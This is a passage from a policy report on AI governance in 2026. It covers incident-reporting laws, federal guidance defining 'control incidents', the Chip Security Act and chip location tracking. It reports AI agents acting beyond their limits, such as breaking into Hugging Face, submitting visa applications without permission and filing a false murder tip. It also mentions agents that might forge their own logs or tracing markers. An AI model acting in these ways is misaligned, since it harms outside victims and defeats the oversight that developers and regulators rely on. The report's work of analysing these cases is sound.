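Zaheed Kara, who wrote the GovAI brief, published it on 18 September. He argues that current rules do not reliably ensure that companies report incidents, that independent investigators examine them, or that other developers learn from them. He takes the recent cases as evidence, because the public heard of them from researchers, victims, government testers and companies' voluntary statements. He makes seven recommendations:

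1. Require reports of near misses.
2. Cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Make it possible to trace an agent to its developer more reliably.
5. Specify which data developers must keep.
6. Try out "safe harbour" arrangements, which give some legal protection to companies that report early and candidly.
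7. Require developers to plan how they will fix a failure, check that they have done so, and spread the lessons across the industry.

The second recommendation fits the 2026 record best, since the disclosed incidents happened during training or evaluation. It would matter even more if a government made evaluations compulsory, because developers would then run more tests of dangerous abilities, sometimes with safeguards off, and officials would need to know how earlier tests had gone wrong.

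Better tracing would also have helped. Hugging Face spent several days dealing with an unidentified attacker. If the agents' traffic had carried a reliable marker, the company could have called OpenAI at once. But agents able to fake their own logs might remove or forge such a marker, so an identifier outside their control would be safer.

None of the seven recommendations directly requires a company to search for incidents it has not noticed. The false tip and the January break-in both stayed hidden because no one had searched for them, and a broader definition alone would not have revealed them. Anthropic's review of its old transcripts is a better model, and the company urged other laboratories to do the same. A legislature could require developers to search their records again whenever someone discloses a new type of incident.

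### The case for a narrow duty

A spokesperson for California's Office of Emergency Services defended SB 53 to Mission Local by saying that it "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Including near misses could make the number of reports much larger. Wei and Heim cite a medical ratio of up to 300 near misses for every incident. At 300 to one, the 15 or so disclosed cases that reached outsiders would imply about 4,500 near misses. That ratio is an upper estimate even for hospitals, and nobody knows whether it holds for AI agents. But California's officials must by law review every incident report that a developer sends, and a few serious cases could easily get lost among thousands of reports of blocked connections.

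Companies also have legal reasons to say little. A candid report may set out what failed, when the company discovered it and what its engineers knew. Hoefer notes that this information could be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next failure. According to CNA, if an agent commits what would be a crime, the Justice Department could argue that its developer acted recklessly. Matias and Zhang think New York's RAISE Act already gives some actors an incentive to avoid reporting.

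A safe harbour would reduce this problem, but legislators would have to decide what it protects. If it only kept the report out of court, investigators could still build a case from the company's logs and emails. If it protected the company from liability for the incident, a careless developer could escape the consequences by reporting it quickly. The first version seems preferable, though it would reassure companies less.

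The last argument for a narrow duty is that companies disclosed a great deal without being required to. Anthropic published its first three cases nine days after OpenAI's disclosure. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company also paused outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models. OpenAI, whose leaders had opposed SB 1047, now wants a stronger SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

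This record is less reassuring than it looks. OpenAI disclosed its incident after the victim had, the press revealed the German case, and Google took about four months to confirm its incident. Most of the disclosures also came after a scandal had drawn attention to the whole industry. It is hard to know whether Anthropic would have searched its transcripts without that attention. Reporting rules need to work in years without a scandal.

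The objections about volume and candour are much stronger against requiring companies to report near misses than against requiring them to report completed intrusions. Legislators could require a report whenever an agent gains unauthorised access to an outsider's system or submits something to a public authority without permission, even if no one is harmed. This rule would have covered the Hugging Face attack, the visa applications and the false tip, and would have produced dozens of reports in 2026 rather than thousands. Near misses would fit better in a confidential, voluntary channel like aviation's, at least until officials know how many there are. This approach would be narrower than GovAI's first recommendation but much broader than California's current law.

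### The White House demand

The visa applications prompted the first federal demand for reports of this kind. On 9 October the White House's new Super Intelligence Force ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI) told developers to disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that the force's statement described this as a national security obligation rather than a voluntary step, but specified no penalty or means of enforcement. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) called the directive a rare effort by this administration to exert more power over AI companies.

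Its legal force is therefore weak. Federal law has no general reporting duty, and a task force cannot create one just by announcing it. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force first met formally on 15 October and did not discuss new laws or rules at that meeting. According to CNA, the Federal Trade Commission might still investigate a developer that kept quiet if the developer had misled customers about safety.

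AI companies may comply with the demand anyway, since they have good reasons to stay on friendly terms with the White House. The task force's leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". But companies that want to comply need to know what counts as an incident and whom to tell.

The task force gave that job to Emil Michael, the defence undersecretary for research and one of its vice chairs. He is to build a system for laboratories to warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, in which users get past a model's safeguards. The task force has until 12 February 2027, 120 days from its first meeting, to decide how the government should handle the technology. Michael will have to choose between learning and accountability, which Wei and Heim found hard to combine, and the leaders' warning points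 towards accountability.

### The federal practices

The day after that meeting, the national standards institute (NIST), an intelligence agency (NSA) and the civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA) published voluntary guidance with a very different tone. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) contains ten practices, from preparation and monitoring to shutdown, recovery and reporting.

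The central term, "SI control incident", means an event in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise either the limits its operator has set on the task or the measures that keep humans in charge. The event does not have to affect anyone outside the company. In an ordinary cybersecurity incident, an information system is the target, whereas in a control incident the AI system is the source. An agent that breaks into another company causes both. A control near miss is an event that did not become an incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

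The Hugging Face attack fits this definition easily, since nobody had told the agents to leave the test. The visa applications do too. Anthropic's July cases are harder to classify, because a human mistake had led Claude to treat what it attacked as targets. The guidance helps somewhat, since its examples of control incidents include an agent exploiting a misconfiguration that a person introduced. The false tip is difficult for a different reason, which is that Anthropic had not expressly banned form submissions. But the definition also covers implicit limits, and few people would think that permission to browse the web includes inventing a witness to a murder. The company decides whether a tip in a spam folder is "significant", and the agencies list severity scores as future work.

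The definition excludes actions that an attacker causes, for example by hiding instructions in a web page that the agent reads. This makes sense for research into why models disobey, but it is less useful to a victim, who suffers the same break-in either way. Michael's system may cover these cases, since it is meant to include hacks and jailbreaks.

In the guidance, the agencies ask companies to meet any existing legal duties, share details of control incidents and near misses voluntarily with NIST and the NSA, and inform the public as early as feasible where appropriate, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. They also ask companies to preserve model weights and test environments as far as an investigation needs them, which resembles GovAI's fifth recommendation. The federal guidance is broader than California's rules, covering near misses,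 tests and internal use, but companies can ignore it, whereas California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for failing to report one of a few very serious events.

TechRadar criticises the guidance for addressing the laboratories and not the organisations their agents attack. The complaint is partly fair, because none of the known victims was training or evaluating an agent when it was attacked. But the guidance tells developers to notify affected parties and to open a channel through which outsiders can report incidents. Hugging Face could have used such a channel, provided it could tell whose agents were responsible.

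NIST also plans to revise its general guide to incident response, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. One part would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI, and a possible second part would cover misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions that may cause harm. NIST will study what technical evidence and context organisations need to share when they report an AI incident.

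## From a proposed chip registry to the Chip Security Act

Most of what governments know about AI models and incidents comes from the companies that build the models. Tracking chips could give governments information that depends less on those companies, because other firms make and sell the chips. In April 2024 Convergence Analysis proposed a federal registry of high-end AI chips. Congress has since taken up a narrower proposal, the Chip Security Act, which would require exporters to check whether their chips have ended up in China or another barred country. By early December 2026 congressional leaders had agreed to include it in the annual defence bill.

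### Why officials can count chips

A chip is a physical object that can be in only one place, whereas anyone who gets hold of a model's weights can copy them, perhaps without leaving a trace. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons why computing power is easier to govern than data or algorithms. Officials can detect large clusters, because they need big buildings and a lot of electricity. Officials can also stop a buyer from getting chips, and they can measure computing power by counting chips and checking their speed. Finally, very few companies can make the best chips.

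Nvidia and AMD had more than 95 per cent of the market for high-end AI chips in 2024, according to Convergence Analysis, so BIS could have started a registry with the cooperation of two or three companies. Most other designers kept their chips and rented out access to them. A registry based on sales would miss those chips unless it also covered chips that companies make for their own use.

Training a frontier model takes so many chips that small errors in the records would do little harm. Northgate, the invented company, needed 40,000 chips for Heron 2, and nobody could hide a cluster of that size if the records were off by only 50 chips. Small errors would matter for specialised biological models, though, because a laboratory could train one with only about 100 chips.

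*What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed checking how chips are used as well as counting them. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training, which would require new functions in their built-in software. An inspector could later compare the snapshots with the owner's account of the training run. Officials would also monitor the supply chain, essentially through a chip registry, so that no owner could build up a large secret stock of chips. In practice, the design needs this registry because an inspector can't examine a chip that officials don't know about.

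### Convergence's registry

Convergence proposed that chipmakers register each new chip with BIS and that whoever later sold or transferred it report the new owner. Convergence also considered security features inside the chips but judged them hard to build and probably easy to bypass.

American law already had precedents for both duties, such as the rules on weapons exports, but it had none for making two foreign companies report a sale between them. For example, a data centre in Malaysia might buy 1,000 chips from Nvidia and sell them to a firm in Indonesia a year later. Convergence suggested covering such sales by expanding the Foreign Direct Product Rule, through which Washington controls some goods that foreign companies make with American technology. A company that failed to report could lose access to American suppliers, and so to future chips.

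That threat should work well against a cloud company that needs new chips every year, but it would do little against a shell company set up for a single deal, which is the sort of buyer a smuggler is likely to use.

Convergence expected the executive branch to want a registry soon because of competition with China, and thought Congress was too gridlocked to pass one. It also expected that any registry would not include on-chip security features. It was right about the motive, but otherwise nearly the opposite has happened. Neither Biden nor Trump created a registry, and Congress has come close to passing a bill that allows location checks by software and makes a registry optional.

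At the end of 2024 the United States had export licensing but no chip registry. To export a controlled chip, a company applied to BIS and named the buyer and the intended use. The application recorded where the chip was supposed to go, but nobody had to update it each time the chip moved. Sales inside the country needed no export licence. The cluster reports under Biden's order covered some large American sites, but not individual chips.

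### What 300 inspections can find

If BIS had a chip registry, it could check the registry's accuracy by choosing chips at random from the list and sending inspectors to look for them. If 1 per cent of the chips were missing, each inspection would have a 99 per cent chance of finding the chip in its place. The chance that 300 inspections would all find nothing wrong is 0.99^300, or about 4.9 per cent, so BIS would have about a 95 per cent chance of discovering at least one missing chip.

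The total number of chips hardly affects the result, so 300 inspections work about as well for four million chips as for 100,000. But 1 per cent of four million is 40,000 chips, enough to train Heron 2. BIS would need about 3,000 inspections to have the same chance of noticing that 4,000 chips, or 0.1 per cent, were missing.

The calculation also assumes that inspectors pick individual chips. BIS could make the same 300 checks much more cheaply by visiting ten data centres and looking for 30 chips at each, but it would learn far less. If smugglers had emptied one data centre in every hundred, ten visits would have a less than 10 per cent chance (1 − 0.99^10) of reaching an empty one.

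A missing chip is only a reason to ask questions, since the owner may have scrapped it or sent it for repair. Inspectors need to arrive with little warning, because an owner with a month's notice could borrow chips from another site, although checking serial numbers would make that harder.

### How many chips smugglers move

Nobody has a reliable count of the chips that reach China illegally. Kellerman's *This Chip will Self-Destruct* cites an estimate of about 140,000 in 2024, equal to 10 per cent of China's capacity to train models and 6 per cent of its capacity to run them. Higher estimates put the shares at 40 and 30 per cent. Smugglers probably scattered the chips among many buyers. If one developer had instead gathered all 140,000 in one place, each capable of 10^15 operations per second and running at 40 per cent of that speed, they would have taken about three weeks to perform 10^26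 operations.

Criminal cases account for far fewer chips. US prosecutors charged China-linked smuggling rings over Nvidia processors worth more than $160 million, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. At an assumed $30,000 each, that is about 5,300 chips, less than 4 per cent of the estimate for 2024. Nvidia said in October 2026 that the authorities and the press had found only an insignificant amount of diversion, according to Infobae. This doesn't contradict the estimate, which is meant to include undiscovered smuggling as well.

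Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore and a major Nvidia customer, faces allegations of helping to supply restricted chips to China (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Infobae reports a criminal investigation in the United States. Megaspeed says it obeys export-control laws and will cooperate. Whatever investigators conclude, the case shows why a record of the first sale isn't enough. If a legitimate customer passes chips on, the seller's paperwork still shows the original destination.

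### The diffusion rule and the licences for China

In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies could buy advanced chips with few restrictions. China and other countries under American arms embargoes remained almost completely barred from buying them. The third group, which included most of the world, faced limits on the total computing power each country could import.

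A limit per country makes sense only if the chips stay in the country that bought them, so the rule increased the need to track them. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Commerce Department announced that it would repeal the rule and not enforce it. The department said the rule would have imposed burdensome regulation and damaged relations with the dozens of countries in the middle group. Two days later, House members introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require checks on the chips themselves and set no national limits.

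The Trump administration then moved towards allowing some chip sales to China. In January 2026 BIS began to consider licences case by case for Nvidia's H200, a chip one generation behind the best. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026), a memo from the Institute for Security and Technology, cites an estimate that the policy would let Chinese buyers acquire nearly a million H200s. That is about seven times the estimate for smuggling in 2024. Sellers had to identify downstream users and restrict resale, but Tang and Tran expected officials to find it very hard to check compliance inside China.

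Nvidia has since stopped selling licensed H200s to China, according to Bloomberg reporter Maggie Eastland. Still, the episode shows that one generous licensing policy could add more to China's computing power than years of smuggling under poor tracking.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, proposed adding the Act to the House defence bill in June. He is a Republican from Michigan who sponsors the Act with the Democrat Bill Foster. Under his text, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced data-centre chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. Despite the name, the mechanism need not be part of the chip. It can be any of these:

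| Mechanism | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Someone visits the approved site periodically and audits or counts the chips | Owners may be able to predict the visit |
| Attestation | An American company, its subsidiary or another trusted organisation states periodically that it can account for all its chips | Officials rely largely on the company's word |
| Signals | A trusted server contacts the chip and estimates its location | The location is approximate, and the chip must be online |
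| Another method | Commerce decides that it gives significant confidence | Depends on the method |

A company that uses attestation must also certify that it keeps secure control over the chips' operation, repair and disposal. Commerce can require different mechanisms for different regions and companies. For example, it could accept attestations from a large American cloud company in Germany but require inspections of a new reseller in Singapore.

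If the president signs the Act in late December 2026 with the June deadlines, it will take effect slowly:

1. By July 2027, Commerce reports to Congress on which mechanisms it recommends.
2. By September 2027, it publishes draft rules.
3. By December 2027, it issues final rules, and exported chips need a mechanism.
4. By December 2028, it completes a first assessment of stronger mechanisms, which it could require as late as December 2030.

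Rehman (2026), who disclaims any legal experience, objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the May 2025 bill allowed only 180 days for the first mechanisms. Rehman also criticises the word "periodic", because scheduled inspections give owners time to move incriminating equipment. The criticism of the deadline is fair, given how quickly AI companies buy and replace chips. The criticism of inspections matters only if Commerce writes weak rules, since the June text does not prevent it from requiring unannounced visits.

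A less visible change may weaken the Act more. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026, which Rehman quotes, required the final rule to include a duty to tell BIS whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip was in a permitted place. The June text says the rule "may include" this duty. A Reuters summary in The Standard, from about the start of December, describes reporting to the government as compulsory. If the final law follows the June wording, a company that discovers 500 chips have stopped responding could have no automatic duty to tell anyone.

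### The optional registry

One clause on enforcement comes closest to the registry Convergence proposed. It allows Commerce to verify the ownership and location of exported chips, to keep a record of each chip's location and current end-user, and to demand the necessary information from anyone involved in making, selling, transporting or guarding the chips. These powers would cover many of the foreign-to-foreign sales that worried Convergence, but Commerce does not have to keep the record. Rehman wants Congress to require the record, partly because it could later help countries verify a treaty on AI.

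The cost seems modest. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that under the March version of the bill, BIS would need the equivalent of ten full-time staff, at a total cost of $12 million up to 2031. Companies without an export licence that handle advanced chips would have to supply information on request, which CBO thinks they already have. The estimate covers writing rules, processing licences, finding unlicensed exporters and reporting to Congress, but doesn't mention inspectors. BIS would need either more staff or inspectors paid by the industry to check 300 randomly chosen chips around the world.

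Even a complete record under this clause would leave out chips that stay in the United States, because Huizenga's text expressly does not direct Commerce to apply the requirements to them. That makes sense for a law against smuggling, but it leaves a large gap in oversight of AI models, since many of the most advanced developers are American and much of their computing power is in the country.

### The Act's progress in 2026

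Both parties have supported the bill. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that senators planned to add it and two related measures to their version of the annual defence bill. The AI Overwatch Act would tighten controls on exports of advanced chips to China and give Congress more say over them, while the Match Act would press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking machines.

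The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* confirmed in November that the Senate's version contained all three provisions. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) reported that the House had already passed a defence bill without comparable provisions, so negotiators from the two chambers had to decide whether to keep them. Foster said that the dispute over Nvidia's ties to Megaspeed had won over colleagues.

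Eastland reports that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose consent the negotiators needed, agreed on 3 December to include the measures in the defence bill. Her sources said the bills had changed very little and expected the defence bill to appear within days. As of early December, both chambers still had to pass it. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the Chip Security Act is likely to become law. Its final wording may differ from Huizenga's June text, especially in the choice between "may" and "shall", which determines how much Commerce has to do.

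### The industry's objection and Nvidia's software

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill, calling its requirements new, untested and potentially unworkable, according to Infobae. But Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said in technical discussions with him that they could certainly do it, though they never put that in writing. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment about his account.

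By then Nvidia had built something similar. In December 2025 TRT World reported that the company had privately demonstrated optional software that estimates a chip's location from the time it takes to communicate with Nvidia's servers. Nvidia made a wider monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, generally available in May 2026. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) describes how it works. The customer installs a small program, whose code is public, that reads data about the chips without changing anything and sends the data to Nvidia's cloud service. On the two newest generations of chips, it can also prove cryptographically that the hardware is genuine.

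On 30 November 2026 Nvidia went further and said it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the tool (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). During BIS audits, customers would use it to show which chips they have and where those chips are. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia also plans physical checks after delivery. Nvidia has not said what will happen to customers that refuse, and Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) notes that the company gave no starting date.

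The announcement badly weakens the claim that tracking is unworkable, but it is weaker evidence that tracking catches smugglers. Fleet Intelligence covers just over 100,000 chips, fewer than smugglers may have taken to China in 2024 alone, and the customers who installed it voluntarily are probably not the ones smuggling chips. Nvidia also has a conflict of interest, because it would be reporting on its own customers. An independent organisation could run the servers, or BIS could test Nvidia's results with a few surprise inspections.

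CSET concluded in September 2026 that signals were the cheapest of the three named mechanisms, according to Infobae, which relays MIT Technology Review. The magazine also considers them the hardest to evade. The finding on cost is plausible because another check costs almost nothing once an owner has installed the software, while an inspector has to travel every time. It addresses the industry's worry about expense, but not how accurately signals can locate a chip.

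### What a 10-millisecond reply proves

A signal travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond. If a server contacts a chip and receives the answer 10 milliseconds later, the signal can have travelled at most 2,000 km there and back, so the chip must be within 1,000 km of the server.

The chip is probably much closer to the server than the response time suggests, because cables rarely run straight and the equipment along the way adds delays. An owner can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its answer, but cannot make the signal travel faster. An owner could still cheat by putting another machine near the server to answer in the chip's place. To prevent this, the chip can sign its answer with a secret key stored in the hardware, which works only if nobody extracts the key.

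A response within 10 milliseconds places a chip within 1,000 km of the server, but whether that rules out China depends on where the server is. The nearest part of China to Singapore with large cities is the island of Hainan, almost 2,000 km away, so a chip that responds to a Singapore server in that time cannot be in Hainan or on the Chinese mainland. The same response time to a server in Hanoi would not rule out Guangzhou, which is only about 800 km away. To show that it is outside China, a chip in Hanoi would have to respond within about 1 millisecond, which would place it within 100 km of the server.

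Members of a working group that Tang and Tran consulted described early prototypes as accurate to a few hundred miles, but Voltgrid News reports that CSET puts the best accuracy so far at about 20 miles. At that scale, an error of a third of a millisecond in the round trip is enough to make the result unreliable. The prototypes would be accurate enough for Singapore, but near a border officials would need accuracy close to CSET's best case.

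A slow reply can't show whether a chip is where it should be. If a busy network delays the reply from a chip in Singapore to 25 milliseconds, the chip could be anywhere within 2,500 km, an area that includes Hainan. Officials can repeat the test and use the fastest reply, which is the one least delayed by congestion, but they will still get some false alarms. Tang and Tran report that the working group valued location checks mainly as a way to decide where to look first, for example when a chip stops responding or replies from an unexpected country.

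Location checks most need a registry when a chip stops responding. A smuggler who takes a chip to Shenzhen can disconnect it from Nvidia's servers. If BIS has a list showing that the chip should be responding from Kuala Lumpur, the lack of a response is a reason to send an inspector. Without the list, nobody will notice that the chip has stopped responding unless the seller has kept its own records and checks them.

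### Where a chip is and what it does

Neither a registry nor a location check shows what a chip is computing. A cluster in Norway could be forecasting the weather, answering customers' questions or training a model above 10^26 operations, and its location would be the same. Each kind of record answers a different question:

| Record or check | Who owns the chip? | Where is it? | Who is using it? | What is it computing? |
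|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Yes | As last reported | Not if the owner rents it out | No |
| Location check | No | Approximately, when tested | No | No |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | No | No | Yes, if the customer is honest | Sometimes |
| Monitoring of the workload | No | No | Sometimes | Roughly |

The missing information matters for export controls too, because a Chinese company can rent chips in another country without importing any. Tang and Tran call this the path of least resistance for companies that cannot buy chips. Even a perfect location check would not detect the rental, because every chip would be where its owner said it was.

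The US government has begun to address renting separately. Kasanmascheff explains that a Commerce rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for certain shipments to overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to companies based in China. An operator may also need a licence to start using chips it already owns for such a customer. The Standard reports that the restrictions particularly affect Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. The House has also passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let Commerce require licences for remote use that poses a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

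These rules depend on cloud companies knowing their customers, as did the identity checks in Biden's cloud proposal. A customer can hide behind an intermediary or divide its work. Suppose officials want to detect any training run of 10^26 operations. If a developer splits one evenly among ten companies' clusters, each company sees only 10^25. Some members of the working group concluded that thresholds might have to be ten times lower for this reason. Lower thresholds would cover many more harmless customers, such as academics and start-ups. Finding the parts of a divided run could also require comparing payment details and patterns of use across accounts.

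Restrictions on one route can also push buyers to another. Tang and Tran expect that tighter rules on renting could increase smuggling, and that legal sales of chips to China could reduce the demand for renting. Officials therefore need information about both smuggling and renting. A fall in smuggling after the Chip Security Act would not by itself show that Chinese developers had less computing power.

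A government that wants to test frontier models could use a chip registry to find out where to ask questions. Officials would still need the legal power to demand answers, and the registry would not show whether a model was dangerous.

### Chips that America does not control

The United States can regulate Nvidia's chips abroad because Nvidia has to obey American law. It has much less control over chips that Huawei designs and a Chinese factory makes. Tang and Tran's estimate of nearly a million H200s was more than twice the number of comparable chips they expected Chinese factories to make in 2026, which implies that the factories would make fewer than half a million. That could still be several times the estimated number of chips smuggled in 2024. An American registry would therefore already miss a substantial and probably growing share of China's computing power.

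Tracking might even speed up that growth. Tang and Tran argue that each extra layer of monitoring gives other countries a reason to prefer their own hardware, and that Washington loses influence as they switch. Chinese officials have reportedly made some companies buy domestic chips before approving imports. The June text partly addresses this concern by requiring Commerce to assess foreign competition every year and allowing it to waive the Act's requirements if they put American companies at an undue disadvantage and certain other conditions are met.

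The argument is stronger over a decade than over the next few years. China was already trying to replace American chips before Congress considered tracking them, and the H200 licences did not appear to change its plans. Its companies also kept seeking Nvidia's products, legally and illegally, which suggests that domestic chips were not yet good or plentiful enough. A registry that covers most of the world's best chips for five years could still be useful, provided officials remember it is incomplete.

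### Privacy and allies

Owners have reasons to keep their chips' locations private. A government list of every exported chip would carry the same risk of sabotage that made McKernon and colleagues leave out data-centre addresses. A company's inventory can also reveal its plans to competitors. Location signals are less revealing, since they show only a rough area and nothing about what the chips are doing. Tang and Tran found that experts worried much more about monitoring workloads, which may need detailed data on how customers use the chips.

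China's cybersecurity regulator has raised a different concern, that location features could give the United States a back door into Chinese systems. Nvidia firmly denies this, according to TRT World, and says its software cannot switch off a chip. Huizenga's text of the Act says that nothing in it directs Commerce to require a kill switch or any mechanism that meaningfully weakens a chip's cybersecurity. That wording doesn't prohibit Commerce from requiring a kill switch, so a foreign government might reasonably want to know whether Commerce could do so.

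Allies may dislike the idea even if they trust the technology. Convergence predicted substantial resistance to a global duty to report transfers, because it would extend American surveillance to deals between companies in other countries. A European cloud company might have to tell Washington about chips it moves from France to Spain. Some countries also restrict sending data abroad, and the June text requires Commerce to explain how its rules would work there.

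The sponsors reply that tracking can replace stricter limits. The original bill, the *Chip Security Act* (Rep. Huizenga's office, 2025), argued that better detection of smuggling would allow more flexible export controls, with larger and faster shipments to partners. A country that the diffusion rule had placed in the middle group would benefit, because it would get more chips in return for showing that they had stayed in the country. But the June text only asks Commerce to recommend looser controls, so partners would have to accept the checks before knowing whether the controls would be loosened.

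Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 under which advanced chips would need a licence to operate and would have to verify it before connecting, Infobae reports. If Washington could withdraw the licence, it could disable a foreign data centre. That power would resemble the kill switch that the present bill avoids.

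## What had been implemented, and what mandatory evaluations need from it

The table shows each tool's status at the end of 2024 and in December 2026. "Proposed" means that officials or legislators had published a draft. The last three rows add mandatory evaluations for comparison.

| Tool | Place | End of 2024 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model registry | US | Absent (Biden's reporting order in force, quarterly reports proposed) | Adopted but not yet applying in New York and proposed in Congress, in both cases for developers, not models |
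| | EU | Adopted but not yet applying | In force for notification of the largest models; adopted but not yet applying for the database |
| | China | In force | In force |
| Incident reporting | US | Absent | In force in California; adopted but not yet applying in New York and Illinois; proposed in Congress |
| | EU | Adopted but not yet applying | In force for the largest models; adopted but not yet applying for high-risk systems |
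| | China | In force for illegal content; proposed for cybersecurity incidents | In force for both, but not for other AI failures |
| Chip registry | US | Absent | Proposed, as an optional record in the Chip Security Act |
| | EU | Absent | Absent |
| | China | Absent, as far as is publicly known | Absent, as far as is publicly known |
| Mandatory evaluations | US | Absent | Proposed in Congress |
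| | EU | Adopted but not yet applying | In force for the largest models |
| | China | In force, mainly for content | In force, mainly for content |

The US federal government requires less of AI developers now than it did in 2024, when the largest had to answer questions from BIS. All the requirements now in force in the US come from states.

### The 2024 forecast

In *2024 State of the AI Regulatory Landscape*, a Convergence Analysis review from May 2024, Cheng and McKernon predicted that the United States, the EU and China would all require reports of "severe" AI incidents within two to three years (between May 2026 and May 2027). They expected "severe" to cover large financial losses, injury or death, and disruption of critical infrastructure. They also allowed for rules that cover AI only as part of a wider field, such as cybersecurity or healthcare.

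On these terms the forecast was right about the EU, where the reporting duty for the largest models began in August 2025. It was right about China in a weaker sense, because the cybersecurity rules of November 2025 cover an AI failure only if it causes a cybersecurity incident. Whether it was right about the United States depends on whether state laws count. California already requires reporting, and New York's and Illinois' laws will take effect within the forecast period, but a federal duty will almost certainly come too late. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the main federal bill on the subject, would give officials 180 days to set up a reporting channel. Even if the president signed it at Christmas 2026, the channel might not open until late June 2027.

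The prediction came true, but it mattered less than that suggests, because few of the agent incidents of 2026 did as much harm as Cheng and McKernon had in mind. But they called mandatory reports of severe incidents "only the minimum base layer", and also wanted near-miss reports and a confidential channel. No country yet has a general requirement for developers to report near misses.

### Knowing which model to test

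An evaluator can't test a model without knowing that it exists and who can give access to it. A registry can supply this information, but British and American officials have tested models without one. Britain opened its AI Safety Institute in 2023 with evaluations of advanced AI as a core function, and the United States soon set up its own. In August 2024 the American institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to new models before release. By the end of that year the two institutes had published the results of joint tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. President Trump's order of June 2026 also relies on developers' consent.

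This is strong evidence that testing doesn't need a registry, but it comes from companies that agreed to take part, and mandatory evaluations are meant for developers that would refuse. Still, officials can demand access from any company they know of if the law lets them, and the companies at the frontier are all well known.

The case for a registry is stronger where there are many products. McKernon and colleagues describe the EU's rules on chemicals, under which a company must register any substance it makes or imports in quantities above one tonne a year. The company submits safety data, which European and national officials evaluate. Without the register, they would find it very hard to decide which substances to examine. The 868 generative AI services on China's list pose a similar problem. A team that spent a week on each would need nearly 17 years to test them all.

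A registry is therefore helpful for testing frontier models and close to necessary for choosing among hundreds of smaller ones.

### Learning of it in time

Evaluators need time to arrange access, prepare questions, run the tests and let the developer fix any problems the tests reveal. Trump's order gives them 30 days, and the EU's notification rule often gives them more.

If a law requires test results before release, the evaluator must be told about the model in advance. This notice can take several forms. A drug company gives it by applying for approval. Providers in China give it by starting the joint filing and test, and they can't launch until officials are satisfied. A separate notification matters more in the EU, where developers don't need permission to launch.

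Late notice does the most harm when a model's weights are public, because nobody can recall them. A model for internal use has no release date, so a deadline counted back from release never applies to it. The attack on Hugging Face involved a model that OpenAI had not released, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Notice for such models has to come before training or internal use.

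### Being sure that none is hidden

A developer that illegally trains a model in secret will not report it, but chip and compute records could give officials reason to suspect the model exists, even if nobody inside the company talks.

The EU and China both require evaluations without a chip registry, so officials don't need one to test the models that developers declare. There is also a practical reason why Europe has no chip registry. Cheng and McKernon point out that governments regulate the part of the supply chain where they have most influence. American companies dominate the market for high-end AI chips, so Washington can act on hardware, while the EU has concentrated on the companies that sell AI in Europe. A European registry would depend heavily on American companies for its data.

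In 2026, the companies behind the disclosed incidents were well known, so hidden developers were not the main problem then either. Officials did not know what those companies' agents had done, and chip records would not have shown it.

Chip records are therefore helpful but not necessary for domestic evaluations. They would matter much more in an agreement between rival states, because each would want evidence that the other was not training models in secret.

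### Learning what earlier tests missed

Suppose a model does something dangerous once in every 10,000 conversations. An evaluator who tries 1,000 conversations has about a 9.5 per cent chance of seeing it (1 − 0.9999^1000). If the public has ten million conversations with the model each day, the fault will appear about 1,000 times a day. Users also give models tools and tasks that no evaluator thought of.

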